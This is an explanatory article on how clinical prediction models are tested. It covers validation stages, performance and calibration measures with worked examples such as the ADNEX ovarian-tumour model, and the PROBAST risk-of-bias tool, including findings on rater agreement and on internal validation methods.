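# How clinical machine-learning models are tested, and what systematic reviews find about the testing

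## What it means to test a clinical model

Clinical machine-learning models are computer programs that take information about a patient and return an estimate, such as the chance of a heart attack in the next ten years or whether a head scan shows bleeding. Developers build them by fitting a mathematical function to the records or images of earlier patients, called the development data. Testing a model means comparing its output with what turned out to be true in patients whose data was not used to build it and, in the final stage, finding out whether patients do better when their doctors use it. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 new clinical prediction models a year. Few reach the later stages of testing. Most research is on the early stages, and studies of how a model affects care are scarce even for tools in routine use.

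### Three kinds of model

QRISK3 is a risk score that general practitioners in the UK use to estimate a person's chance of cardiovascular disease over ten years. It combines about twenty facts, including age, blood pressure, smoking, cholesterol and migraine, into one percentage, which doctor and patient can weigh when deciding on a preventive drug such as a statin. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues, 2026) reports that QRISK3's developers fitted it to the primary-care records of nearly 7.9 million people. QRISK3 is a regression equation, not a neural network, but this makes little difference to how researchers test it. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a single reporting checklist for both kinds of model.

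An image classifier works from pixels. Si and colleagues describe one, a deep-learning model that checks CT scans for suspected bleeding inside the skull and moves likely cases up the queue for a health professional to read. To score such a model, testers need a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. For a scan, that might be the agreed reading of several radiologists.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text. A doctor can type in a description of a patient and ask for the most likely diagnoses. The answer is a paragraph, usually without probabilities, so someone has to grade it as right or wrong before most of the measures below can apply.

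### From held-out data to a randomised trial

Tests run roughly from cheap to expensive, and from no effect on patients to a direct one.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Held-out data from the same source (internal validation) | Do the patterns the model learned hold in other patients of the same kind? |
| Data from a different source, usually another hospital (external validation) | Does performance survive a change of patients, equipment and record-keeping? |
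| Comparison with clinicians | On the same cases, how does the model do against clinicians, and how do clinicians do with its help? |
| Silent trial | Does the model work on live patients, with data as they actually arrive, while its output stays hidden from those giving treatment? |
| Early live use | Can clinicians work with the model safely, and what do they do with its advice? |
| Randomised trial | Does care or health improve when chance decides who gets the model? |

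*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out much the same sequence of tests for models that would help choose heart-rhythm drugs, and adds monitoring after launch for drifting accuracy, inequity and safety events. Its list of checks for a silent trial covers problems that a stored dataset conceals: whether the inputs are available, how late they arrive, how many are missing, and how often the model meets a kind of patient it was never meant for. Temporal validation, which tests a model on later patients from the same hospital, falls between internal and external validation. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) report in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* that methodologists sometimes call it a weak form of external validation.

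The word "validation" has two meanings in this literature. In medicine it usually means testing a finished model. Machine-learning researchers also use "validation set" for the data on which they tune a model's settings and choose between versions of it. *Convolutional neural networks*, an introduction for radiologists, describes a training set to fit the model, a validation set to tune it, and a test set to use ideally once, at the very end. A developer who keeps the version with the best score on the tuning data is selecting partly for luck, so that score will tend to overstate the model's performance. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, read 201 papers on deep learning for medical images and found that 118 used the word for tuning alone, 74 for testing alone and nine for both. Readers therefore have to check a paper's methods to learn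 which meaning a reported "validation accuracy" has.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that readers may take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use, even though many models that have gone through some form of validation perform poorly. Performance also varies between places and over time, so one good result doesn't show that a model will perform well elsewhere or later. The TRIPOD+AI group says there is no such thing as a validated prediction model, and prefers the word "evaluation".

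### The measures

The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues applied it to 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. Doctors often use a risk threshold of 10%. Women at or above it get extensive cancer surgery, and women below it get a more conservative operation. ADNEX put 578 women at or above the threshold, of whom 414 had cancer (true positives, TP) and 164 did not (false positives, FP). Of the 316 women below it, 296 had benign tumours (true negatives, TN) and 20 had cancer (false negatives, FN).

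| Measure | Definition | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN), the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags | 95% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP), the share of patients without it whom the model leaves unflagged | 64% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged patients who have the disease | 72% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it | 0.91 |
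| Observed/expected ratio | Actual number of cases divided by the sum of the predicted risks; ideally 1 | 1.23 |
| Calibration intercept | Whether risks are too low (above 0) or too high (below 0) overall | 0.81 |
| Calibration slope | Whether risks are too extreme (below 1) or too timid (above 1) | 0.93 |
| Net benefit at threshold t | TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t), where N is the number of patients | 0.44 |

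Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value all depend on the threshold above which a model's score counts as positive. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination without requiring a choice of threshold. Discrimination is only how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who don't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

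Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: among patients given a 10% risk, about one in ten should turn out to have the disease. To get the slope, an analyst fits the equation

log odds of disease = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

to the test patients, and b is the slope. To get the intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates a. ADNEX's intercept of 0.81 means that the odds of cancer were about 2.2 times what the model gave (e to the power 0.81), so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk nearer 20%. A model can thus rank women very well and still tell them the wrong number.

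Net benefit accounts for the harm that errors do, and the choice of risk threshold, t, reflects a judgement about that harm. Someone willing to operate at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer properly treated, so each false positive gets a weight of t/(1 − t), or 1/9. The net benefit of ADNEX is then 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9, or 0.44. Without a model, extensive surgery for all 894 women scores 0.43 and extensive surgery for nobody scores 0. The gain from the model is therefore real but much smaller than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest. Compared with treating everyone as high risk, using the model spares 296 women unnecessary extensive surgery but misses 20 cancers. At nine to one, avoiding those 296 operations is equivalent to properly treating about 33 cancers.

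Not everyone would accept a ratio of nine to one. When researchers asked clinicians in different countries about ADNEX, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. Because thresholds vary, analysts plot net benefit over a range of them in a decision curve. Decision curves can also compare models. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* used them to compare QRISK3 with a newer score, QR4, and found a slightly larger net benefit for QR4.

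### Why one number is never enough

Positive predictive value is perhaps the figure a doctor most wants, since it concerns the patient the model has just flagged. It is also the figure that carries over least well from one clinic to another, because it depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 200 of 1,000 patients (20%) have the disease. The test correctly flags 180 of the 200 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, so its positive predictive value is 180/260, or 69%. In a clinic where only 20 patients in 1,000 (2%) have the disease, the same test flags 18 of them and 98 healthy patients, and the value drops to 18/116, about 16%. Developers of imaging models often assemble test sets with as many diseased as healthy patients, and a predictive value from such a set may not be valid in any real clinic, as *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning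 in medical imaging* points out.

AUROC depends on case mix, the make-up of the patient population, although it does not depend on prevalence in that way. In the QRISK3 developers' own validation cohort, the score's AUROC for men was 0.858. Kastrati and colleagues tested QRISK3 and two other guideline-recommended scores on UK Biobank, a research cohort of some 500,000 people, and found AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.69 for men. Part of that gap probably arises because UK Biobank recruited only people aged 40 to 69, and much of a score's ability to separate people who will have a heart attack from those who won't comes from age.

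More seriously, AUROC depends only on how the predicted risks rank patients, not on the size of those risks. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 700 have an actual risk of 1%, 200 have 12% and 100 have 40%, which makes 71 expected events. A model that doubles every risk gives these patients 2%, 24% and 80% and predicts 142 events. It ranks the patients correctly, so its AUROC is the same as with the correct risks, a respectable 0.87. But if doctors treat at a risk of 20%, the correct risks lead them to treat 100 patients, 40 of whom would have had the event, while the doubled risks lead them to treat 300, 64 of whom would have had it. Net benefit falls from 0.025 to 0.005.

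*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two cardiovascular risk scores on 2 million UK patients. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for a version of the older Framingham score. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would have selected 206.

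A single calibration statistic can miss a problem that another reveals. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. It had an AUROC of 0.81 and an observed/expected ratio of 1.01, close to the ideal of 1. But the calibration slope, which should also be 1, was 0.72 because the model overestimated risk for patients it placed above 20%. In their breast-cancer example, the slope was near 1, but there were 27% more recurrences than predicted. They therefore advise plotting predicted against observed risk over the whole range. The flaw in the heart-attack model may not matter much, because the plot shows very good calibration between 5% and 10%, where differences in risk are more likely to change treatment decisions, and a patient at 30% instead of 40% would probably get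 the same care.

Some popular measures are poor choices for testing clinical models. Accuracy is the share of patients classified correctly, so a program that calls everyone healthy is 98% accurate when 2% of patients are ill. The F1 score, common in computer science, averages sensitivity and positive predictive value. It ignores true negatives, the people without the disease who are correctly spared treatment. In a 2024 overview, Van Calster and colleagues checked 32 measures for whether the correct probabilities get the best expected score, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or properly weighs the consequences of errors. Only F1 failed both tests. When they recalibrated the ADNEX model, adjusting its predicted risks to fit the new patients, accuracy and F1 got worse even though the risks were now closer to the truth. They recommend reporting at least the AUROC, a calibration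 plot, net benefit and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the disease.

Even that full set cannot show that a model benefits patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe how predictions can become harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a model might predict that one group of patients will survive poorly after a treatment. If doctors then stop offering the group that treatment and its members die sooner, the prediction will look accurate at follow-up. A model can therefore have good discrimination and calibration while harming patients, and only a comparison of patients treated with and without the model would reveal the harm.

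### What a systematic review can count

Much of the evidence on how well researchers carry out these tests comes from systematic reviews, which search the literature by a stated method and summarise every paper that meets stated rules. Binuya and colleagues' review of guidance papers illustrates how reviewers find and select papers. They searched nine databases for papers from January 2000 to January 2022 and found 16,207 records. Two researchers independently read the titles and abstracts and narrowed these to 131. They found 51 more through reference lists and experts, and kept 70 after reading the full texts. In a review of models, the reviewers would then record each study's design and results, judge its risk of bias (usually with a questionnaire called PROBAST) and, if the studies are similar enough, pool the figures in a meta-analysis.

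Systematic reviews depend on what the original papers report. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* found 35 eligible studies but could reconstruct the counts of true and false positives and negatives for only 20, in part because some computer-science papers gave only measures such as F1. It also cautions that most published studies report positive results. Reviews miss any test that a company or hospital never wrote up. When reviewers say that few papers assessed calibration, they cannot always tell whether the other studies skipped the check or did it and left out the result.

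Checklists are the usual remedy for incomplete reporting. TRIPOD+AI, which has 27 items, covers studies that build or evaluate prediction models, DECIDE-AI covers early live use, and CONSORT-AI covers trial reports. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends the same division to cancer researchers. Checklists alone may not improve reporting much. The first TRIPOD came out in 2015, but *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development* reviewed models built from health records between 2009 and 2019 and found little or no improvement over time. Papers often failed to define the prediction problem clearly or to present the final model in full, and researchers outside the original team cannot test a model without those details.

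## How reviewers judge validation studies

Reviewers judge each study's methods as well as collecting its AUROCs, because flawed methods can make those figures misleading. They usually use PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool, which was published in 2019 after a panel of 38 experts had worked on its contents. Bias here means systematic error in the reported performance, which can make a model look better or worse than it is. A study rated "high risk" gives little reason to trust its figures, though the model itself may still be good.

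### PROBAST step by step

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the questionnaire but keeps the four steps of the original 2019 version, which had 20 questions. Reviewers first write down which patients and outcome they want a model for, at what point in care and over what period. They then note whether the paper builds a model, tests one or does both. Next, they answer signalling questions in four domains and rate each domain as low, high or unclear risk. Finally, they combine the four ratings into one.

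| Domain | Questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2 | Where the data came from, and which patients the researchers included |
| Predictors | 3 | Whether the inputs meant the same thing for every patient, and would be available when a doctor needs the prediction |
| Outcome | 6 | How the researchers defined and established the outcome, and whether they knew the predictors when they did so |
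| Analysis | 9 | Number of patients, missing data, overfitting, choice of performance measures |

The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information", and the questions are worded so that "yes" is always the good answer.

Suppose researchers build a model to predict, on admission, which pneumonia patients will die in hospital. They test 25 possible predictors on 400 patients, of whom 40 died. They included everyone admitted over two years, so the participants domain is at low risk of bias. Death is easy to establish, so the outcome domain is also at low risk. But one predictor is a blood culture result that arrives two days after admission, so reviewers would answer "no" to the question about whether predictors are available at the time of prediction. In the analysis domain, 40 deaths for 25 predictors is 1.6 events per predictor, far below the traditional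 minimum of ten. The researchers also dropped every patient with a missing value, so reviewers would answer "no" to the question about handling missing data.

A "no" doesn't automatically put a domain at high risk. Reviewers have to judge whether the flaw matters, and they might overlook the blood culture if it hardly affected the predictions. They have less room for judgement when they rate the whole study. One domain at high risk puts the study at high risk, and a low rating requires all four domains to be low. The reasoning is that a well-chosen group of patients can't make up for a bad analysis. The drawback is that a study with one serious flaw gets the same label as a study with six. Moons and colleagues allow an exception for a model without external validation. If its developers used a large dataset and validated it internally, and the other three domains are fine, reviewers may change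 the overall rating from high to low.

Reviewers rate a study's applicability separately from its quality. Even a flawless study of hospital inpatients may be of no use to someone who wants a model for general practice.

### What reviewers found in 2018–19 and in the pandemic

The broadest application of PROBAST to machine learning is *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models developed using supervised machine learning techniques* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2021). The reviewers searched PubMed for papers from 2018 and 2019 and screened a random tenth of the 24,814 records. They found 152 studies that had developed a model using a method other than regression, such as a random forest or a neural network. Of these studies, 94 developed models to predict a future outcome and 58 to make a diagnosis.

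The 152 sampled papers contained 1,429 models. The reviewers rated one model per paper, the one its authors recommended or, if they recommended none, the one with the best discrimination. Nineteen papers also tested their model on external data, and the reviewers rated those tests separately, for a total of 171 assessments. They judged the risk of bias to be high in 148 of these (87%, 95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). High risk was slightly less common among the external validations (79%) than among the developed models (88%).

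Nearly all of the high overall ratings come from the analysis domain. The reviewers rated 128 of the 152 developed models (84%) at high risk there, compared with 36 (24%) for participants and 14 (9%) for predictors. One high-risk domain is enough for a high overall rating, so all 128 are among the 133 models rated high risk overall, and only five were rated high because of other domains alone. The 87% therefore mostly reflects problems with statistical analysis, and is much weaker evidence that researchers chose the wrong patients or measured the wrong things.

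The review excluded models that read images or signals, so its findings don't directly apply to software that reads scans. Andaur Navarro and colleagues cite an earlier review of deep learning for medical imaging, which judged 58 of 81 studies to be at high risk of bias.

COVID-19 then set off a rush of model-building. Moons and colleagues report 381 models for predicting the course of the disease in the first 15 months alone. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a living review, which means its authors keep updating it. An update cited by Andaur Navarro and colleagues covered 57 studies using machine learning, all at high risk of bias because of small samples, missing calibration results and internal validation that relied on splitting the data into training and test sets.

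*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021) reviews papers and preprints from January to early October 2020 on models that use chest X-rays and CT scans. It concludes that none of the models had potential for clinical use, because of flawed methods, underlying biases or both.

The papers in the *BMJ* review came out before the pandemic, and 87% of the review's assessments ended in the same rating. Haste during the emergency probably contributed to the later results, but it doesn't fully explain them.

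### Bad methods or bad write-ups

Some of the answers that Andaur Navarro and colleagues gave for the 152 developed models show how often papers left reviewers guessing.

| Signalling question | Yes or probably yes | No or probably no | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were there enough patients with the outcome? | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Did the researchers deal with overfitting and optimism? | 50% | 39% | 11% |
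| Did they handle missing data properly? | 13% | 41% | 46% |
| Did they handle continuous and categorical predictors properly? | 24% | 22% | 53% |
| Did they evaluate suitable performance measures? | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Did they establish the outcome without knowing the predictors? | 41% | 7% | 52% |

The problems in the first two rows are mainly with conduct. The papers usually gave enough information to judge the methods, which were often poor. In the last row the problem is mostly with reporting, since the reviewers found a fault in only 7% of models and could not tell in half. Missing data involves both problems. Of the 82 models that the reviewers could judge, missing data was handled badly for 62, typically by excluding patients with incomplete data or filling every gap with an average.

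Poor reporting alone probably does not explain the 87%. Under the PROBAST rules, reviewers rate a domain "unclear" when information is missing, and high risk only when they have found something wrong. Fuller reporting would change some unclear ratings to low risk, but it would also expose flaws that papers now leave out.

The TRIPOD+AI checklist covers whether a paper tells readers what the researchers did, while PROBAST is used to judge whether they did it well. A researcher who writes "we excluded all patients with missing values" has reported the handling of missing data adequately, but a PROBAST reviewer may mark the study down for the exclusion. To measure reporting by itself, de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues turned TRIPOD+AI and its companion checklist for abstracts into a scoring tool, which they presented in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, published online in December 2025. The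 tool has 37 main items and 136 smaller elements, with separate versions for papers that develop a model, evaluate one or do both. It is meant to let reviewers compare fields, and follow one field over time, using the same scoring rules.

### Does a high rating predict poor performance?

A tool that rates nearly every model at high risk of bias may be fair, or it may be useless for telling models apart. *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021) compared the tool's ratings with how models performed on new data, using a registry of cardiovascular models published between 1990 and 2015.

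The full questionnaire took up to an hour per model, so reviewers made a short form with six questions. These covered how the outcome was assessed, the number of events per predictor, the handling of continuous predictors, missing data, the selection of predictors one at a time, and correction for overfitting. Using the full questionnaire, the reviewers rated 98 of 102 models at high risk of bias. Using the short form, they rated 96 of those 98 at high risk, and none of the other four.

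They then rated all 556 models in the registry that had at least one external validation. Of these, 527 (95%) were at high risk and 20 at low risk. For each validation, the researchers calculated how much discrimination the model had lost, counting from the chance level of 0.5:

change = (AUROC in new data − AUROC in development data) / (AUROC in development data − 0.5)

A fall from 0.70 to 0.60 is therefore a loss of half. The median loss was 11.7% for high-risk models and 0.9% for low-risk models. A model with an AUROC of 0.80 in its development data would fall to about 0.765 with the first loss and 0.797 with the second. High-risk models still lost more, 8.8% against 1.4%, when Venema and colleagues kept only validations in closely matching populations, so differences between the old and new patients might explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. The gap also remained after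 a statistical adjustment for features such as sample size and the years between development and validation.

On average, the rating separates better evidence from worse, but it is a poor guide to any single model. A quarter of the validations of high-risk models showed a loss in discrimination of a third or more, while another quarter showed a gain of at least 2.6%. The low-risk group is also very small, with 28 validations against 1,113. The study covers only discrimination because too few papers had reported calibration in a comparable way. Its models all date from 2015 or earlier, so the size of the effect may well differ for neural networks.

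Among the high-risk models, those with fewer flaws on the short form of the questionnaire generally lost less discrimination. When 95% of models get the same label, the number and kind of flaws are more useful to a reader than the label. So reviews that publish their answers to each question, as the *BMJ* review did, are more useful than those that give only the overall result.

### How well raters agree

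In Venema's set of 102 models, two reviewers working independently gave the same overall rating 90% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two people who each rate 92% of studies high risk at random will agree on about 85% of them. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. Here it is (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or about 0.33.

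*Systematic metareview of prediction studies* (2023), which draws on 139 systematic reviews, reports lower agreement. Kappas ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 for the four domains, and from −0.14, which is worse than chance, to 0.49 for individual questions.

Kappa understates agreement when nearly all ratings fall into one category, because little room is left for agreement beyond chance. Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, therefore used Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that is less affected by this problem. Six raters who had never used PROBAST independently assessed 20 studies of melanoma prediction models, guided only by the published instructions. Agreement on the overall rating was close to zero (0.07). Among the domains, agreement was lowest in those that demand the most judgement, including analysis,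 and highest for the outcome, since doctors diagnose melanoma by a standard procedure.

The group then spent two long meetings settling its disagreements and wrote a manual with rules specific to melanoma studies. On the next 22 studies, agreement on the overall rating rose to about 0.48, so training evidently helps. But Kaiser and colleagues point out that another group might settle on different rules, so members of one group can learn to agree with each other without agreeing with outside reviewers.

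PROBAST's makers answer these criticisms with ratings from the COVID-19 living review. Twenty-seven pairs of assessors, all with expertise in prediction models or in reviewing them, made 2,167 assessments of 760 models. Agreement on the overall rating was 0.82 for model development and 0.78 for validation. PROBAST's makers attribute this agreement partly to planning, since the assessors had decided in advance how to treat certain questions. The makers advise other teams to do the same and to hold structured meetings about disagreements. In the COVID-19 ratings, such meetings changed answers to individual questions but never an overall rating.

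The comparison somewhat favors the COVID-19 assessors because they used a different statistic, which sets chance agreement at a fixed level however lopsided the ratings are. With two possible ratings, it equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so the 90% agreement in Venema's study would come out at 0.80. The COVID-19 assessors and Venema's raters may have agreed about equally often. Kaiser's raters did agree less often. Before training, pairs gave the same rating 38% to 63% of the time, depending on the domain.

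The conclusion that most prediction studies have serious flaws is fairly safe, since different teams keep reaching it. A review's judgment that a particular study is one of the few good ones is much less certain, so it helps to know who rated the study and by what rules.

### What PROBAST+AI changed

The 2019 questionnaire used the word "bias" both for flaws in building a model and for flaws in testing it. Moons and colleagues separate the two because bias is a gap between reported and true performance, and while researchers are still building a model there is no true performance to misstate. PROBAST+AI therefore has 16 questions on the quality of development and 18 on the risk of bias in evaluation. Both parts share the same 11 questions on participants, predictors and outcome. The remaining five for development and seven for evaluation are about analysis.

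Reviewers would record serious concerns about how the pneumonia model, with its 40 deaths and 25 predictors, was developed. If another team then tested it properly on several thousand patients and found an AUROC of 0.62, that test could be rated at low risk of bias, and it would be good evidence that the model was poor. A well-built model can also be badly tested. Venema's study fits this distinction, since its ratings concerned how researchers had built the models, and those ratings predicted how the models performed in later tests.

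Several of PROBAST+AI's evaluation questions cover mistakes that are common in machine learning. One is about data leakage, where information from the training data gets into the test, and another is about testing a model only on the patients used to build it. A third is about class imbalance. When few patients have the outcome, developers sometimes add copies of those patients or remove some of the others to even out the groups. This can make predicted risks far too high, so PROBAST+AI has a development question on whether the researchers recalibrated the model afterwards and an evaluation question on whether the test data kept the real proportions. Questions throughout the tool also cover fairness between patient groups, such as whether the dataset represents the people the model is for.

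The new version came out of three rounds of voting, with 95 to 144 people responding in each, and a final meeting of 26. Moons and colleagues warn against confusing bias with imprecision, the uncertainty that comes from a small test sample. A small, careful test is imprecise but not necessarily biased. Yet one of the 18 questions on bias is whether the sample was large enough. The distinction also matters for reading older results. In the *BMJ* review, 8 of the 19 external validations fell short on sample size because they had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome.

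### Whether studies have improved

The metareview of 139 reviews found that the share of studies at high risk of bias stayed roughly level up to 2023, despite a series of influential papers on better methods. Those papers may have had no effect, or not enough time to have one. It is also possible that studies did improve but PROBAST could not detect it, because raters agree poorly and so many studies are rated in the worst category.

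*Prediction models for sepsis-associated acute kidney injury*, a more recent review, covers 15 studies and uses the 2019 questionnaire. Its reviewers put 14 of the 15 at low risk in the analysis domain, where the *BMJ* review had put 84% of developed models at high risk. Overall, they rated nine studies low risk, five high and one unclear. Researchers in this field may have learned to do better analyses, but 15 studies on one complication of one illness are limited evidence of that. More lenient reviewers would produce the same numbers, and that explanation is hard to dismiss after Kaiser's experiment.

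Reviews using PROBAST+AI will not immediately resolve the question, because their ratings are not directly comparable with those from the original PROBAST. A study that would once have been rated at high risk of bias because of its small development sample may now get a poor rating for quality and a separate rating for risk of bias.

More tools would not obviously help either. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability, and Ethical Principles* (López Medina, 2026) identifies 46 checklists, guidelines and other frameworks for evaluating clinical AI, including TRIPOD+AI and CONSORT-AI. Only two had been tested empirically, as Venema and Kaiser tested PROBAST. The review also classes only five of 44 frameworks as requiring a complete evaluation, with independent external data and attention to study design. That count is uncertain, because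 the text names six frameworks and the review's own table marks one of them as wrong. The selection is also loose, since it includes a simulation study of sample sizes and a manual on writing prompts but omits PROBAST+AI.

A shorter appraisal is easier to justify because a full PROBAST assessment can take an hour and needs expertise that many doctors and journal editors lack. *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (2026) proposes five questions for a first look at a paper that a medical journal has published or is considering. A quick screen can save readers from spending time on a hopeless model, but no one can say how many bad models would pass this one until someone tests it as Venema and colleagues tested their six questions.

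The January 2026 protocol *Assessing performance, calibration, and explainability of machine learning versus traditional models* describes how one team will use PROBAST+AI in a review of models that predict how patients fare after a brain haemorrhage. Two reviewers will practise on a subset of studies, rate development and validation separately, and report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, with 0.80 or more counting as excellent. If most of the studies end up in one category again, the reviewers could agree on nine ratings out of ten and still have a kappa far below 0.80.

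## Testing on held-out data from the same source

Many of the faults that PROBAST reviewers find arise in internal validation, the first test a model gets. This test is necessary because models overfit, meaning they learn chance patterns in the development data along with real ones, and the chance patterns do not recur in new patients. A model's score on the patients it was built from, known as apparent performance, is therefore usually too high. Statisticians use the term "optimism" for the difference between this score and the model's score in new patients from the same population.

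Collins and colleagues measured optimism using CRASH-2, a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients and fitted a model to each, using four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten columns of random noise. A model built on the whole dataset had an AUROC of 0.815. In small samples, the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was much too high on average. In very large samples, the optimism was negligible.

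### Splitting and resampling

The most familiar remedy is a single random split, in which researchers set aside some of the patients, often 30%, build the model on the rest and test it on those set aside. The method is easy to explain and quick to run, and it may be the only practical choice for a neural network that takes days to train. But it makes poor use of small datasets. With 200 CRASH-2 patients, the model is built on 140 and tested on 60, of whom about nine would have died. The model is worse than one built on all 200, and nine deaths are too few to judge it by. In the simulation, test scores from small splits were too low on average and varied widely. A very large sample solves both problems, but it also removes most of the optimism, so the split adds little.

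A random split is also easy to abuse, because a researcher who dislikes the result can split the patients again until a better one turns up, and readers will not know. In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg wants to abolish random-split validation and treat small prediction studies as only exploratory.

K-fold cross-validation uses every patient's data for both building and testing. With k = 5, researchers divide the patients at random into five equal groups, build a model on four of them and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been the test group once, then average the scores. No patient is scored by a model built on that patient's data. The final model is then built on all the patients. The estimate is slightly pessimistic, because each temporary model had only 80% of the data, and it depends somewhat on how the patients were grouped. Repeating the procedure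 with new random groups and averaging the results reduces that dependence. The groups can still be too small. With ten groups and 40 deaths in total, each group contains about four deaths, too few to check calibration.

Cross-validation gives a fair score only if the same scores were not used to choose the model. Suppose 20 classifiers guess at random, and each is tested independently on 100 cases, half of them diseased. Each scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the 20 is expected to score about 1.87 standard deviations above that average, or about 59%, and the chance that at least one reaches 60% is 44%. With 1,000 cases each, the expected best score drops to 53%. Real candidates are usually tested on the same patients and make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect, but developers often have many models to choose from. Andaur Navarro and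 colleagues found an average of more than nine per paper.

Nested cross-validation scores a model on patients who were not used to choose its settings. An outer loop sets aside one group of patients at a time, and an inner loop runs cross-validation on the remaining groups to pick the settings. The researchers then rebuild the model with those settings and score it on the group that was set aside. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, call this the minimum standard for a single-institution study that is too small to spare a separate test set. The method takes a lot of computing. Five outer groups, five inner groups and 20 candidate settings require 505 model fits. The computing required may partly explain why the method is rare. In *CT and MRI radiomics of bone and soft-tissue sarcomas*, a review of models built on measurements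 from scans, only five of 55 papers used it.

The bootstrap takes a different approach. It estimates the optimism directly and subtracts it:

1. Build the model on all the patients and record its apparent AUROC.
2. Draw patients at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. Some patients will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
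3. Build a new model on this bootstrap sample, repeating every step of the original work, including any selection of predictors.
4. Score the new model on its own sample and on the original data. The difference is one estimate of the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times, average the differences and subtract the average from the apparent AUROC.

Suppose the apparent AUROC is 0.85, and the bootstrap models average 0.88 in their own samples and 0.82 in the original data. The optimism, which estimates how much this way of building a model inflates its AUROC, is 0.88 − 0.82 = 0.06, so the corrected AUROC is 0.85 − 0.06 = 0.79. The 0.82 cannot itself serve as the corrected AUROC because about 63% of the original patients were also in each bootstrap model's training sample.

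In the CRASH-2 simulation, the bootstrap's estimate of the AUROC was closer to the true value than the random split's. The bootstrap can correct the calibration slope in the same way, and developers can then use the corrected slope to fix the model. If the corrected slope is 0.8, multiplying each predictor's weight by 0.8 makes the predictions less extreme.

The overlap between each bootstrap sample and the original data is a weakness when a model is very flexible. In an extreme case, a program memorises every patient in its training data, and the outcome is a coin toss. The program is 100% accurate in its own bootstrap sample. In the original data, it is correct for the 63% of patients who were in that sample and half of the others, or 82% in all. The bootstrap would estimate the optimism at 18 points and the corrected accuracy at 82%, whereas cross-validation would correctly estimate the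 accuracy in new patients at 50%. Few models memorise this completely, but cross-validation is safer for those that come close.

### What developers do

Four reviews give counts for each method: *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, *Diagnostic Risk Prediction Models for Upper Gastrointestinal Cancers*, *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, and *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* (November 2025).

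| Field | Models or studies | Random split | Cross-validation | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer prognosis (machine learning only) | 62 | 40% | 24% | 11% |
| Upper gastrointestinal cancer | 162 | 27% | 22% | 10% |
| Psychiatry | 308 | 27% | 36% | 12% |
| Diabetes | 97 | 39% | 22% | 19% |

Splitting the data at random, which statisticians discourage, is the most common method in three of the four fields. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* found that 39 of 119 studies used the bootstrap, the same number that split their data at random. But there is little sign that the bootstrap is becoming the most common method. *From assistant to collaborator*, a September 2026 review of AI for kidney failure, found it in six of 83 studies.

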